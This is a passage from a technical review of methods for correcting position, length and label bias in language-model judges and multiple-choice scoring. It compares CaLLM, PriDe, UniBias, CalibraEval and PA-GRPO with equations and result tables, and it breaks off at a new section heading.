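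$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Y - f(X))\,G(X)\,\mathbf{1}\{f(X) \in I\}\big]\right| \le \alpha\,\tau_G, \qquad \tau_G = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[G(X) f(X)(1 - f(X))\big]}$$

for every group and every band of confidence $I$. The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the condition in braces holds, and $\tau_G$ allows for random variation in the verdicts.

In the example, the pairs with a longer first answer make up half the total, so the left side is $0.5 \times 0.15 = 0.075$. With $\tau_G = \sqrt{0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.2} = 0.283$, the judge meets the condition only if $\alpha$ is at least 0.27. Changing its confidence to 65% for these pairs and 95% for the others would reduce the left side to zero.

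### How CaLLM adjusts a verdict

CaLLM, the method in that paper, runs the judge once per pair of answers and asks it to state its confidence in the first answer. A language model turns each answer into a vector. CaLLM then subtracts one vector from the other and compresses the difference to between 4 and 32 numbers. Together, these numbers and the judge's confidence represent the pair.

A program called MCGrad then searches this representation for regions where the judge's confidence differs systematically from human verdicts, and adjusts the scores there. It learns the adjustments from pairs with human verdicts and applies them to new pairs, without anyone having to specify the groups in advance.

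CaLLM's adjustment depends on more than the score, so it can change the order of two pairs. In the example above, it could give different scores to pairs that all started at 80%, which neither CalibraEval nor PriDe can do.

### What the guarantees cover

The CaLLM paper proves an upper bound on the remaining bias in a group, meaning the largest gap between average confidence and human preference in any confidence band. In slightly simplified notation, the bound is

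$$\text{bias}_G \le \max_I \frac{\alpha\,\tau_h + P(I)\,(u_I v_I + w_I r_I)}{P(G = 1, I)}$$

Here $P(I)$ is the share of pairs in band $I$, and $P(G=1, I)$ is the share in both the band and the group. The function $h$ is the method's approximation to the group, and $\tau_h$ is the corresponding scale of random variation.

The most important errors appear in the products. Here $u_I$ measures the part of the judge's error that the representation misses, and $v_I$ measures the part of group membership that it misses. Their product is small if either is small, so CaLLM can correct a bias even if it cannot identify the group, provided it can predict the judge's errors. Likewise, $w_I$ measures how poorly $h$ approximates the part of group membership that the representation captures, and $r_I$ bounds the predictable error left after correction.

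If the representation captures neither the errors nor the group, large biases can remain. Suppose a judge always gives the first answer a 50% chance of being preferred, but people prefer it in 70% of pairs in one half of the data and 30% in the other. The judge looks calibrated overall but is wrong by 20 percentage points in each half. If the representation is the same for every pair, no method that relies on it can separate the halves. Adding group membership to the representation removes both products from the bound.

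The division by $P(G=1, I)$ makes the guarantee weak for rare groups. The guarantee also applies to the whole population of pairs, and a small sample may not be enough to achieve the tolerance $\alpha$ it assumes.

Better confidence need not mean better verdicts, so the paper also gives a condition under which accuracy rises. If $f^*$ is the corrected confidence and $C$ the set of pairs whose verdict changes, accuracy improves by at least

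$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,|2f^*(X) - 1|\;\mathbf{1}\{X \in C\}\big] - 2\alpha(\tau^{\uparrow} + \tau^{\downarrow})$$

where $\tau^{\uparrow}$ and $\tau^{\downarrow}$ are the scales of random variation for changes towards the first and the second answer. If 10% of verdicts change and the new ones all have a confidence of 65%, the first part is $0.10 \times 0.30$, or 3 percentage points. Accuracy must then rise unless the calibration error that the tolerance permits is large enough to cancel those points.

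### Position and length errors

The main experiments used Muse-Glimmer-30B, an open model from Meta, as the judge. The five datasets were PKU (safety-related prompts), Chatbot Arena (user votes), PPE (user votes in several languages), RewardBench and MT-Bench. The researchers trained CaLLM on four-fifths of each dataset and tested it on the remaining fifth, rotating the parts so that every pair was tested once.

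A group's error is measured by sorting its pairs by confidence, keeping a running total of the differences between human verdicts and confidence, and taking the range of that total. For each kind of bias, the tables give the largest error of any group, in percent. Platt scaling, an older method, fits one two-parameter curve to human verdicts and uses it for all pairs.

| Dataset | Pairs | Position error, uncorrected | Swap averaging | CalibraEval | Platt scaling | CaLLM |
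|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU | 73,900 | 12.3 | 7.9 | 7.7 | 5.3 | 2.8 |
| Chatbot Arena | 53,800 | 16.1 | 8.2 | 11.2 | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| PPE | 10,200 | 15.0 | 9.1 | 9.3 | 5.8 | 5.4 |
| RewardBench | 3,000 | 7.4 | 6.1 | 7.7 | 7.2 | 6.9 |
| MT-Bench | 709 | 15.9 | 14.3 | 16.7 | 15.2 | 13.4 |

Swap averaging had a lower position error than CalibraEval on four of the five datasets. With a second judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its error was lower on only two. These results do not show which method makes verdicts more consistent, because the error compares stated confidence with human preferences.

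Much of the error in this table is probably general overconfidence. Temperature scaling in its usual form only makes confidence more or less extreme and cannot remove a preference for the first answer, yet it reduced position error from 12.3% to 5.6% on PKU and from 16.1% to 6.6% on Chatbot Arena. Accuracy also rose slightly, so the version tested may have moved the decision threshold a little too. CalibraEval and swap averaging are at a disadvantage on this measure because they do not learn from human verdicts how confident a judge should be.

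Length error is harder to remove with one curve for all pairs, and here CaLLM's advantage is much clearer:

| Dataset | Length error, uncorrected | Length control | Platt scaling | CaLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU | 22.5 | 21.2 | 18.6 | 5.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 16.2 | 13.2 | 9.5 | 4.5 |
| PPE | 16.1 | 14.5 | 11.7 | 7.5 |
| RewardBench | 13.1 | 7.6 | 10.3 | 5.2 |
| MT-Bench | 16.2 | 14.6 | 18.5 | 13.5 |

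Length control, the correction by Dubois and colleagues, reduced length error on every dataset but increased position error on RewardBench from 7.4% to 9.6%.

CaLLM also reduced errors linked to the judge's own model family by a median of 46%. Overall, it had the lowest error in 11 of 14 comparisons with the uncorrected judge and the bias-specific corrections. The three exceptions were on the smallest datasets, RewardBench and MT-Bench.

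The paper reports no strong evidence of remaining miscalibration in 12 of the 14 cases, but this is a weak result on a small dataset. CaLLM's position error on MT-Bench was still 13.4%, though chance could explain much of it with only 709 pairs.

### Naming a bias and changing the judge

CaLLM's errors usually fell further when the researchers gave it information on which answer was longer, which came first and which came from the judge's model family. Length error on PKU dropped from 5.6% to 2.8%, and position error on Chatbot Arena from 3.7% to 2.5%. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the judge, however, position error on MT-Bench rose from 11.8% to 12.0%, a change well within the margin of error.

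PKU provided a partial test of the theory that CaLLM can correct a group's bias without identifying the group. A classifier given the representation could not tell the position groups apart better than chance, yet CaLLM reduced position error on PKU from 12.3% to 2.8%. This result is less striking because temperature scaling, which uses no information about position, had already removed more than half of the error.

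CaLLM can also work with a closed judge, as long as the judge outputs its confidence. When the researchers took the answer vectors from Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, a small separate model, position errors hardly changed. Length error increased on every dataset, for example from 5.6% to 7.4% on PKU, but mostly stayed below that of the other corrections.

### Accuracy and the need for human verdicts

CaLLM raised accuracy by an average of 4.6 percentage points over the uncorrected judge. Accuracy rose from 63% to 69% on PKU, from 63% to 68% on Chatbot Arena and from 86% to 93% on RewardBench. Platt scaling reached 64%, 65% and 88% on the same three benchmarks. On MT-Bench, CaLLM reached 81%, the same as the best of the other corrections.

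Some of this gain may come from learning human preferences directly rather than correcting the judge. On PKU, CaLLM learned from roughly 59,000 human verdicts and a representation of the answers, which is enough to train a preference model. The experiments do not include a model trained on the same data without the judge's confidence, so they cannot separate the two effects. If people favour long answers for no good reason, CaLLM will learn that preference too.

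The experiments also don't show whether CaLLM's verdicts stay the same when the two answers are swapped. CaLLM defines bias in terms of average errors within groups, and a judge can have the right average confidence in both positions while contradicting itself on individual pairs. An evaluator who needs both calibration and consistency could average over the two orders first and then calibrate the result. *DIAL* (2026) also combines position debiasing with calibration to human preferences.

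A simpler correction may be the better choice when there are few human verdicts. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (Morandi, 2026) compared two methods for judges that score one answer at a time. With 100 labelled examples, a linear correction reproduced the distribution of target scores about twice as well as a flexible neural method, but the neural method kept improving with more labels.

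## Written-out answers, reasoning and questions with several right options

PriDe, CalibraEval and the other methods that correct output probabilities need one probability per label, read at the point where the model gives its answer. Many uses of language models do not provide this. A chat model may begin its reply with "Sure", a reasoning model may write pages before it names a letter, and a commercial interface may return only text. Some questions also have several right options.

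### Replies that do not begin with a letter

First-token scoring compares only the labels' probabilities and ignores everything else the model might write. Suppose a chat model starts its reply with "Sure" 97% of the time and gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 1.2%, 0.9%, 0.6% and 0.3%. Softmax over the four labels turns these into 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, which looks like an ordinary answer. Dividing by a prior can rebalance the four probabilities, but they cover only 3% of the model's replies, and the replies that start with "Sure" may favour a different option.

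In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured how often the most probable label at the first token differs from the answer the model writes. They told six open chat models to answer MMLU questions with a single letter, and trained a classifier to recognise the chosen option in the written reply. The two answers differed on 51.4% of questions for the 7B chat version of Llama-2, 13.2% for the 70B version and 9% to 15% for three Mistral models.

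On OpinionQA, a set of survey questions about public issues, the disagreement reached 66.2%, partly because the models often refused to answer. Telling a model to start its answer with a letter usually reduced the disagreement but did not eliminate it. A sample answer in the prompt could also distort the first token. After an example ending in "Answer: C", Llama-2-70B chose C about 85% of the time under first-token scoring, while its written answers were spread more evenly.

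*Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by much the same group, compared written answers with first-token answers corrected by PriDe. It also measured the entropy of each question's answers when the options were reordered. The entropy is 0 if the model always chooses the same content and 1 if it chooses two contents equally often. The first-token figures in the table are uncorrected.

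| Model | Disagreement | Accuracy, first token | Accuracy, written | Entropy, first token | Entropy, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 56.8% | 30.2% | 50.8% | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Llama-2-7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 43.1% | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| Llama-2-13B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Mistral-7B | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% | 0.52 | 0.52 |

For Gemma-7B and Llama-2-7B, the first token and the written answer disagreed on more than half of the questions. Even after PriDe corrected the first tokens, the written answers had a lower RStd and higher accuracy. Mistral-7B usually started its answers with a letter, and PriDe reduced its RStd and raised its accuracy. Wang and colleagues estimated a separate prior for each of the 57 subjects, so each prior was based on fewer questions than in the original experiments.

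These models are now old, and scoring written answers also has problems. The two studies report accuracies of 41.0% and 43.1% for Llama-2-7B's written answers, although they used the same instruction. The model also refused every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject, which counts as a failure when written answers are scored but not in first-token scoring.

A later paper, *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025), starts the model's reply with a fixed phrase so that the first token the model generates should be the answer letter. This raised first-token accuracy and worked better than putting similar guidance in the prompt.

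Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, show that the problem still exists and how to detect it. They asked Qwen3-4B to forecast how many of 100 readers would correctly answer a quoted multiple-choice question, allowing only 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 as the forecast. On 118 of 120 prompts, the model's most probable next token was a letter that answered the quoted question. The five numbers together typically had a probability of about $10^{-15}$.

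Across three Qwen3 models, those tiny probabilities predicted the reader's success no better than chance, even though they looked like a forecast once rescaled to sum to 1. Their ranking score (AUC) was 0.49, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Starting the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about" raised the score to 0.62.

Guo and colleagues point out that methods such as contextual calibration and PriDe assume that the evaluator reads the answer from the right position in the model's output. Evaluators could also read the wrong position in an LLM judge's output. In OpenCompass, an evaluation package, 27 of 131 judge configurations quote a question with lettered options and then take the first A or B in the judge's output as its verdict.

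An evaluator can check for this by adding up the label probabilities before rescaling them. Guo and colleagues treat a median total below 0.5 as a warning. A low total doesn't prove failure. In a test of whether models knew their answers were right, the ratio between the probabilities of "True" and "False" was informative even though both were almost zero.

### Why a prior has little effect after reasoning

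If a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the probability of a label depends on what it has written. Let $r$ be one possible chain of reasoning for the prompt $x$. Then

$$P(d_i \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\, P(d_i \mid x, r)$$

By the time the model reaches its answer, it has usually written which option is right and only has to repeat the letter, so the last factor is close to 0 or 1. Most of the model's uncertainty comes from which reasoning it happens to write, and the label probabilities after a single chain do not measure that.

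Suppose a model assigns probability 0.99 to A and 0.01 to B after reasoning, and the prior is 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. Dividing each probability by its prior gives $0.99/0.7 = 1.414$ and $0.01/0.3 = 0.033$, or 0.977 and 0.023 after rescaling. A's logit was 4.60 above B's, and the correction reduces that lead by only 0.85. The prior for A would have to exceed 0.99 to change the answer.

PriDe would also underestimate the bias. Suppose that the model's reasoning leads it to the same content in both orders on 90% of two-option questions, while on the other 10% it picks whatever is at A. On the consistent questions, A gets 0.99 in one order and 0.01 in the other, so PriDe's formula gives a prior of 0.5. On the biased questions, A gets 0.99 both times and the prior is 0.99. The average prior is about 0.55, which is too close to 0.5 to change any answers, including those to the biased questions.

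CalibraEval would have the same difficulty, because a threshold can separate two scores near 0.99 only if it falls in the tiny gap between them. Masking, by contrast, acts on every token of the reasoning, so it could change the reasoning itself, for better or worse.

A high probability after reasoning doesn't show that the answer is right. *Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) found that models became more confident when they reasoned before choosing, and that the increase was larger for wrong answers. Reasoning can also discard useful information in a judge's probabilities. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) took the probability-weighted average of the possible verdicts instead of the most probable verdict. With this averaging, judges were more accurate without chain-of-thought in 30 of 40 comparisons.

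An evaluator can get a less extreme distribution over the letters by running the model many times and counting its answers. If 12 of 20 chains end in A and 8 in B, the estimates are 0.6 and 0.4, and correcting for a prior of 0.7 for A would change the choice to B. But each run requires a full chain of reasoning, and with the same number of runs the evaluator could instead vary the order of the options and take a vote.

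### How much bias remains after reasoning

In the 2023 experiments, asking gpt-3.5-turbo to reason step by step barely reduced its label bias. Newer models benefit more. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026), Li, Li and colleagues repeated the answer-moving test on MMLU with eight models. The table shows the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between the best and worst placements of the correct answer when the prompt contained no examples.

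| Model | Direct answer | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-30B (mixture of experts) | 8.6 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-235B (mixture of experts) | 12.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

The gap shrank in six of the eight models. With five examples in the prompt, reasoning cut Qwen3-1.7B's gap from 56.9 to 5.5 points but widened GPT-5.2's from 2.2 to 8.1.

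Some models with low bias in English had much higher bias in other languages. With reasoning, Qwen3-32B had a gap of 2.9 points in English and 29.5 in Arabic, and GPT-5.2 had a gap of 3.6 in English and 20.8 in Chinese. DeepSeek-V4 stayed below 4 points in all five languages. Each placement outside English used 1,425 questions, so chance alone could produce a gap of up to about two points.

Li and colleagues conclude that models trained to reason at length have almost no position bias, but the evidence on multiple-choice questions comes from two DeepSeek models. Longer reasoning reduced the accuracy gap for V3.2, while V4 already had little bias and became slightly less accurate. The accuracy gap can also be small even when answers change, because the changes can cancel out, as they did in the reversal test on GPT-6.1 Sol.

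Other studies found that reasoning did not help or made the bias worse. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) used four small models' choices to estimate their attitudes to risk and a parameter for position bias. When the models explained their reasoning first, this parameter rose from 0.17 to 2.63 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.38 to 1.52 for Ministral 3 8B and from 0.72 to 2.13 for Gemma 2 9B. For Qwen3-8B it changed sign, from 0.31 to −1.14. The choices also generally became more deterministic, which may account for part of the increase.

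These results may differ because the questions are of different kinds. Reasoning can determine which MMLU option is correct, but a choice between two gambles has no correct answer, and the model may produce an argument for whichever option it already favours.

Results on judges partly support this explanation. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that reasoning models tended to favour the last option, but much less on factual questions than on questions of human preference. DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a specialised reasoning model, had a similar tendency, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. In *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), judges decided which of two texts was easier for students to understand, and showed position bias mostly when the texts were close in difficulty.

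The order of the answers can still sway a judge when one answer is correct, if the judge cannot easily tell which one it is. *FormalRewardBench* (2026) asked models to pick the correct one of two formal mathematical proofs. Claude Opus 4.5 was right 85.0% of the time when the correct proof came first and 69.7% when it came second. For DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a small model specialised in proofs, the figures were 94.9% and 9.8%.

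*Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how far the first answer's share of wins differed from 50% when judges saw every pair in both orders. The bias ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen3-8B. The researchers had predicted that three judges designed to reason, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2, would all stay below 5 points, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro did, at 3.8. Reasoning judges were generally less biased than small, cheap ones, but an evaluator still needs to swap the order of the answers to find out whether a particular judge is reliable.

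### Interfaces that return only text

When an interface does not return probabilities, an evaluator can send the same prompt many times and count the replies. The interface's temperature setting, which controls how random the replies are, has to allow variation. At temperature zero the model gives nearly the same answer every time, and the counts reveal little about its probabilities. If a label's true probability is $p$, the standard error of its share in $N$ replies is

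$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

Zheng and colleagues drew 100 replies per prompt from gpt-3.5-turbo, which gives a standard error of 5 percentage points for $p = 0.5$ and 3 for $p = 0.9$. Halving the error takes four times as many replies.

The error matters most on close questions, which are also the ones where a prior can change the answer. If the model's true probabilities are 52% for A and 48% for B, A will not get more replies than B in about 38% of samples of 100 replies.

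Rare labels cause a different problem, because a label with a probability of 1% has a 37% chance of never appearing in 100 replies. The evaluator then replaces the zero with a small value, and the choice of value affects the prior. Using 0.005 instead of 0.001 in one of four rotations raises the label's average log-probability by 0.40, which makes its estimated prior about 1.5 times as large relative to the other labels. Using more estimation questions reduces random error but not the effect of this arbitrary choice.

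Sampling also removes much of PriDe's cost advantage. At 100 replies per prompt, the 1,150 prompts for a test of 1,000 four-option questions become 115,000 replies. The evaluator has to sample every question, not just the estimation questions, because PriDe divides the probabilities on the others too, and a single reply gives only a letter. Asking every question once in each of the four rotations and taking a majority vote needs only 4,000 replies, though the votes are noisy and sometimes tie.

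Showing a judge each pair of answers in both orders can reveal its average position bias without repeated sampling. Suppose the log-odds that the judge prefers the first answer shown are $q + \beta$ in one order and $-q + \beta$ in the other, where $q$ is the difference in quality and $\beta$ is the position effect. Their average is $\beta$, which is what PriDe calculates with two options. Each pair gives only two verdicts, so the estimate has to pool many pairs.

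*BayesJudge* (2026) estimates position effects from swapped verdicts in this general way. On SummEval, a collection of news summaries with human ratings, Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favored the second answer, with an estimated effect of −2.35. The estimate was −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In 908 comparisons, the order affected Haiku's verdict. It chose whichever answer came second both times in 794 of these, and whichever came first both times in one. An evaluator can use such an estimate to detect position bias in a judge, but not to determine which answer is better when the judge's two verdicts contradict each other.

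Users can't mask a model's components through these interfaces, however many replies they sample, because the replies show only the components' combined effect and only the provider can switch any of them off.

### Questions with several right options

Corrections for single-answer questions do not carry over easily to questions that ask for every correct option. *SATA-BENCH* has about 1,600 such questions, each with 3 to 15 options and at least two correct answers. The best model tested, OpenAI's o3 (now an old model), found the exact set of correct answers on only 41.8% of them.

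A simple approach is to select every option whose first-token probability exceeds a threshold, which the researchers chose using 100 separate questions. To add PriDe, they estimated a different prior for each number of options. Where they had too few questions with a given number of options, they also used questions with more options, keeping the first few values of the prior and rescaling them to sum to 1. For example, a ten-option prior that begins 0.12, 0.20 and 0.05 becomes a three-option prior of 0.32, 0.54 and 0.14. This assumes that the model's relative preference among A, B and C stays the same when the list gets shorter. A model that favours the last option would break this assumption, because C is last in a list of three but not in a list of ten.

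The paper's worked example of the division, in which the top answer changes from A to B, mistakenly gives C a score of 1.0 instead of $0.1/0.2 = 0.5$. B still comes first, but such an error could add a wrong option when the evaluator selects every option above a threshold.

With a fixed threshold, PriDe lowered the share of exact matches in all seven models tested and made the labels' selection rates match their true frequencies much less closely. A threshold tuned for the original probabilities may no longer suit the corrected ones. PriDe's assumptions are also doubtful for questions with several right options. If a model lists its answers in alphabetical order, the first token tends to be the earliest correct letter, so the probability of C depends on whether A is also correct and not just on the content of C.

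The researchers' own method, Choice Funnel, turns the task into a series of single choices:

1. Compute the first-token probabilities of the remaining options and divide them by the prior.
2. Select the option with the highest result, remove it from the list and relabel the rest.
3. After the first selection, add "None of the above" to the options.
4. Repeat until the model chooses "None of the above" or a selected option has a probability above 90%.

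In the prose description, the method stops when the probability falls below the threshold, but in the printed algorithm it stops when the probability rises above it. The algorithm's rule fits the researchers' explanation that probability concentrates on the last correct option once the others are gone.

PriDe helped inside this procedure, where each step asks for only one option. The table shows exact matches in percent.

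| Model | Threshold | Threshold with PriDe | Choice Funnel without PriDe | Choice Funnel with PriDe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 7B | 2.97 | 1.76 | 26.00 | 29.27 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 13.82 | 7.58 | 17.45 | 19.88 |
| Bloomz 7B | 11.27 | 7.09 | 16.36 | 20.18 |

Choosing one option at a time accounts for most of the improvement, and PriDe adds 2.4 to 3.8 points. For Phi-3, the full method took 6,339 passes through the model, compared with 1,650 for the simple threshold and 15,517 for asking a yes/no question about every option.

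Label bias is probably not the main difficulty on questions with several right options. Models usually selected too few options, and telling three of the models how many were correct raised their average exact-match rate from 33.0% to 54.0%.

### Eliminating wrong options first

Another use of PriDe is to discard unlikely options before the model makes its final choice. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Option-ID Based Elimination For Multiple Choice Questions*, divide the label probabilities by the prior to get $P_d$, then remove every option for which

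$$\log P_d(d_i) < \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log P_d(d_j)$$

They relabel the remaining options without changing their order, run the model again and choose the label with the highest corrected probability. For example, if the corrected probabilities are 0.45, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.05, their average logarithm is −1.75, which corresponds to a probability of 0.17. The last two options fall below 0.17 and drop out, and the model then chooses between the first two.

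A second version removes only the least likely option in each round until one is left. It needs more passes, and the model may discard the correct option in an early round.

Elimination depends on PriDe's correction, because label bias can otherwise push the right option below the cut-off. On arithmetic problems with seven options, elimination without PriDe lowered Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy from 74.2% to 65.1%. When the correct answer was always option A, the same procedure raised accuracy from 92.9% to 98.9%.

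The main experiments used six open models with 9 to 32 billion parameters. The table gives their average accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Options | PriDe alone | Below-average options removed | One option removed at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timedial, times in dialogues | 3 | 84.4 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| Arithmetic | 7 | 69.6 | 75.9 | 76.1 |
| Proverbs that fit a story | 10 | 70.0 | 72.1 | 72.0 |
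| MMLU-Pro, harder exam questions | 10 | 46.3 | 48.9 | 48.2 |

The gain was smallest with three options, where there are few to eliminate. Zhu and colleagues note that removing below-average options never discards a correct answer that PriDe alone would have chosen, since the highest-scoring option is always at or above the average. However, the model can still choose a wrong option in the second run.

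That second run doubles the computation for most questions, so comparing elimination with PriDe alone is not quite fair. Combining PriDe with a second, reversed order of the options also takes two passes, but Zhu and colleagues did not include this among their baselines, so it is unclear whether elimination is the better use of the extra pass.

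## PriDe, UniBias and CalibraEval tested on the same models

PriDe, UniBias and CalibraEval differ in what they require from an evaluator and what they can change. The table describes each method as originally published, for questions with $n$ options.

| | PriDe | UniBias | CalibraEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Label probabilities | Attention heads and feed-forward vectors | Label probabilities |
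| Examples for fitting | Unlabelled questions, often 5% of the test | 20 per class if labelled, about 40 if not | Unlabelled pairs, either the whole test or about 10% of it |
| Passes for fitting | $n$ per question | One per example, plus one per example for each candidate mask | Three per pair |
| Passes per later question | One | One | One |
| Number of options | Any, with a separate prior for each number | Any fixed set of labels | Two |
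| Assumed constant across inputs | The preference for each label | The biased components and the labels they favour | The curve from observed to corrected probabilities |
| What it can change | Each label's logit, by a fixed amount | Everything that later layers compute from the masked components | The threshold between the two labels |

*SATA-BENCH* notes that PriDe was designed for tests with a fixed number of options, usually four. CalibraEval is narrower still and has to be extended before it can handle four options.

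The UniBias experiments left out PriDe, and the CalibraEval experiments left out UniBias. In 2026, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (not the group that proposed PriDe) ran all three as baselines for their own training method, permutation-aware GRPO (PA-GRPO).

### Models, benchmarks and measures

The models were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, the last two with their "thinking" mode switched off. Three of the four judging benchmarks, MT-Bench, PreferenceBench and RewardBench, also appear in the CalibraEval experiments. The fourth, JudgeBench, contains pairs in which one answer is objectively more correct. The multiple-choice benchmarks were ARC-Challenge, GPQA (graduate-level science questions written by experts) and TinyMMLU, a sample of 100 MMLU questions. Each model saw every pair of answers in both orders and every four-option question in all 24 possible orders.

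Accuracy is the share of correct answers over all orders. The other two measures have different definitions for the two kinds of task:

- Consistency is the share of pairs on which a judge prefers the same answer in both orders. On a multiple-choice question, it is the share of the 24 orders that give the most common answer, averaged over questions.
- Consistent accuracy is the share of pairs that a judge gets right in both orders. On multiple-choice questions, it is the share on which the most common answer over the 24 orders is correct.

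A model that always answers A has a consistency of 0% as a judge but 25% on multiple-choice questions, because each option is labelled A in six of the 24 orders. The two kinds of score therefore can't be compared.

### Where each correction helped or hurt

Each cell gives accuracy and then consistency, in percent. The unadjusted models answered directly, while the PA-GRPO models reasoned first.

| Model and method | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | PreferenceBench | RewardBench | GPQA | ARC-Challenge | TinyMMLU |
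|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, unadjusted | 59.6 / 25.2 | 35.0 / 34.8 | 60.8 / 22.6 | 60.5 / 31.5 | 27.3 / 40.0 | 73.0 / 82.5 | 54.2 / 68.9 |
| PriDe | 65.6 / 46.2 | 49.1 / 16.2 | 81.6 / 69.1 | 65.1 / 52.8 | 31.0 / 49.1 | 79.1 / 83.0 | 59.7 / 69.5 |
| UniBias | 68.5 / 59.4 | 50.2 / 23.0 | 79.7 / 65.6 | 68.4 / 64.4 | 32.3 / 56.1 | 80.4 / 90.0 | 61.1 / 76.5 |
| CalibraEval | 62.3 / 42.1 | 49.3 / 15.7 | 70.4 / 44.4 | 60.7 / 34.4 | 28.3 / 48.2 | 74.4 / 71.0 | 55.6 / 72.1 |
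| PA-GRPO | 77.6 / 88.0 | 57.1 / 58.3 | 86.2 / 87.2 | 71.0 / 82.7 | 32.1 / 57.2 | 89.3 / 92.9 | 67.9 / 81.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, unadjusted | 71.2 / 56.3 | 43.9 / 45.5 | 82.3 / 70.2 | 79.3 / 73.8 | 32.5 / 48.2 | 90.5 / 94.7 | 67.4 / 79.6 |
| PriDe | 72.6 / 66.7 | 51.2 / 48.8 | 81.5 / 72.6 | 80.9 / 79.1 | 34.4 / 56.9 | 91.2 / 94.9 | 68.9 / 79.9 |
| UniBias | 67.0 / 52.7 | 52.2 / 26.1 | 75.8 / 55.4 | 66.6 / 45.9 | 34.6 / 54.3 | 89.9 / 94.1 | 71.3 / 81.0 |
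| CalibraEval | 72.4 / 62.1 | 49.7 / 56.4 | 76.5 / 72.8 | 80.4 / 71.2 | 33.5 / 49.8 | 90.1 / 91.0 | 63.5 / 75.5 |
| PA-GRPO | 78.8 / 86.4 | 60.1 / 70.0 | 88.9 / 89.6 | 84.4 / 88.9 | 42.3 / 72.4 | 95.0 / 97.5 | 73.2 / 88.6 |
| Qwen3-32B, unadjusted | 78.5 / 83.4 | 55.4 / 62.1 | 84.9 / 85.1 | 85.4 / 84.3 | 40.4 / 59.9 | 94.5 / 97.2 | 76.5 / 86.0 |
| PriDe | 77.2 / 86.1 | 56.8 / 63.5 | 85.1 / 86.7 | 86.9 / 88.2 | 49.7 / 73.1 | 95.5 / 97.4 | 79.9 / 84.1 |
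| UniBias | 76.5 / 85.6 | 56.2 / 64.0 | 87.2 / 91.1 | 85.7 / 85.9 | 46.9 / 68.9 | 94.5 / 95.8 | 81.0 / 89.3 |
| CalibraEval | 78.8 / 79.1 | 52.9 / 61.0 | 83.7 / 87.2 | 85.5 / 86.7 | 48.0 / 72.2 | 93.9 / 96.8 | 80.3 / 83.3 |
| PA-GRPO | 81.4 / 91.6 | 59.4 / 75.2 | 90.2 / 92.1 | 90.5 / 92.1 | 54.1 / 75.1 | 96.0 / 98.3 | 86.8 / 91.8 |

PriDe had the steadiest results. It raised accuracy in 19 of the 21 combinations of model and benchmark, and consistency also in 19. The gains were largest for Llama as a judge, where average accuracy rose from 54.0% to 65.4% and average consistency from 28.5% to 46.1%. For the Qwen models, 11 of the 14 changes in accuracy were smaller than two points.

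UniBias was the best correction for Llama, with an average accuracy of 66.7% in judging and 57.9% on multiple-choice questions (up from 51.5%). It seriously harmed Qwen3-8B's judging, lowering average accuracy from 69.2% to 65.4% and consistency from 61.5% to 45.0%, although the model improved slightly on multiple-choice questions. Qwen3-32B did not have this problem. The mask may have removed heads that the 8B model needs to compare two long answers, or the search may have found a poor mask.

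Of the three methods, CalibraEval helped Llama the least, and it lowered consistency in nine of the 21 combinations. On judging tasks, it roughly matched PriDe's consistency with Qwen3-8B (65.6% on average, compared with 66.8%) and barely changed Qwen3-32B's. Its results were erratic on multiple-choice questions, which it was not designed for. Llama's consistency on ARC-Challenge dropped by 11.5 points, while Qwen3-32B's on GPQA rose by 12.3.

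### Balanced labels, contradictory verdicts

On JudgeBench, all three corrections raised Llama's accuracy by 14 or 15 points, but only to about 50%, the accuracy of random guessing. Consistency fell from 34.8% to 23.0% with UniBias and to about 16% with PriDe and CalibraEval.

According to the appendix of the PA-GRPO paper, UniBias cut Llama's RStd from 21.6 to 5.0 points, the lowest value of any method on that benchmark, including the trained models. With two labels, RStd is half the gap between the recalls, so the recalls for A and B differed by 10 points. With UniBias, the judge still gave contradictory verdicts on 77% of pairs, meaning that it chose the same letter in both orders. For the recalls to differ by 10 points, it must have chosen one letter twice on about 43.5% of pairs and the other letter twice on about 33.5%.

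The correction made the judge choose the two letters about equally often, but its choice still depended very little on which answer each letter labeled. The correction would have looked successful to an evaluator who checked only RStd.

### Training on reordered questions

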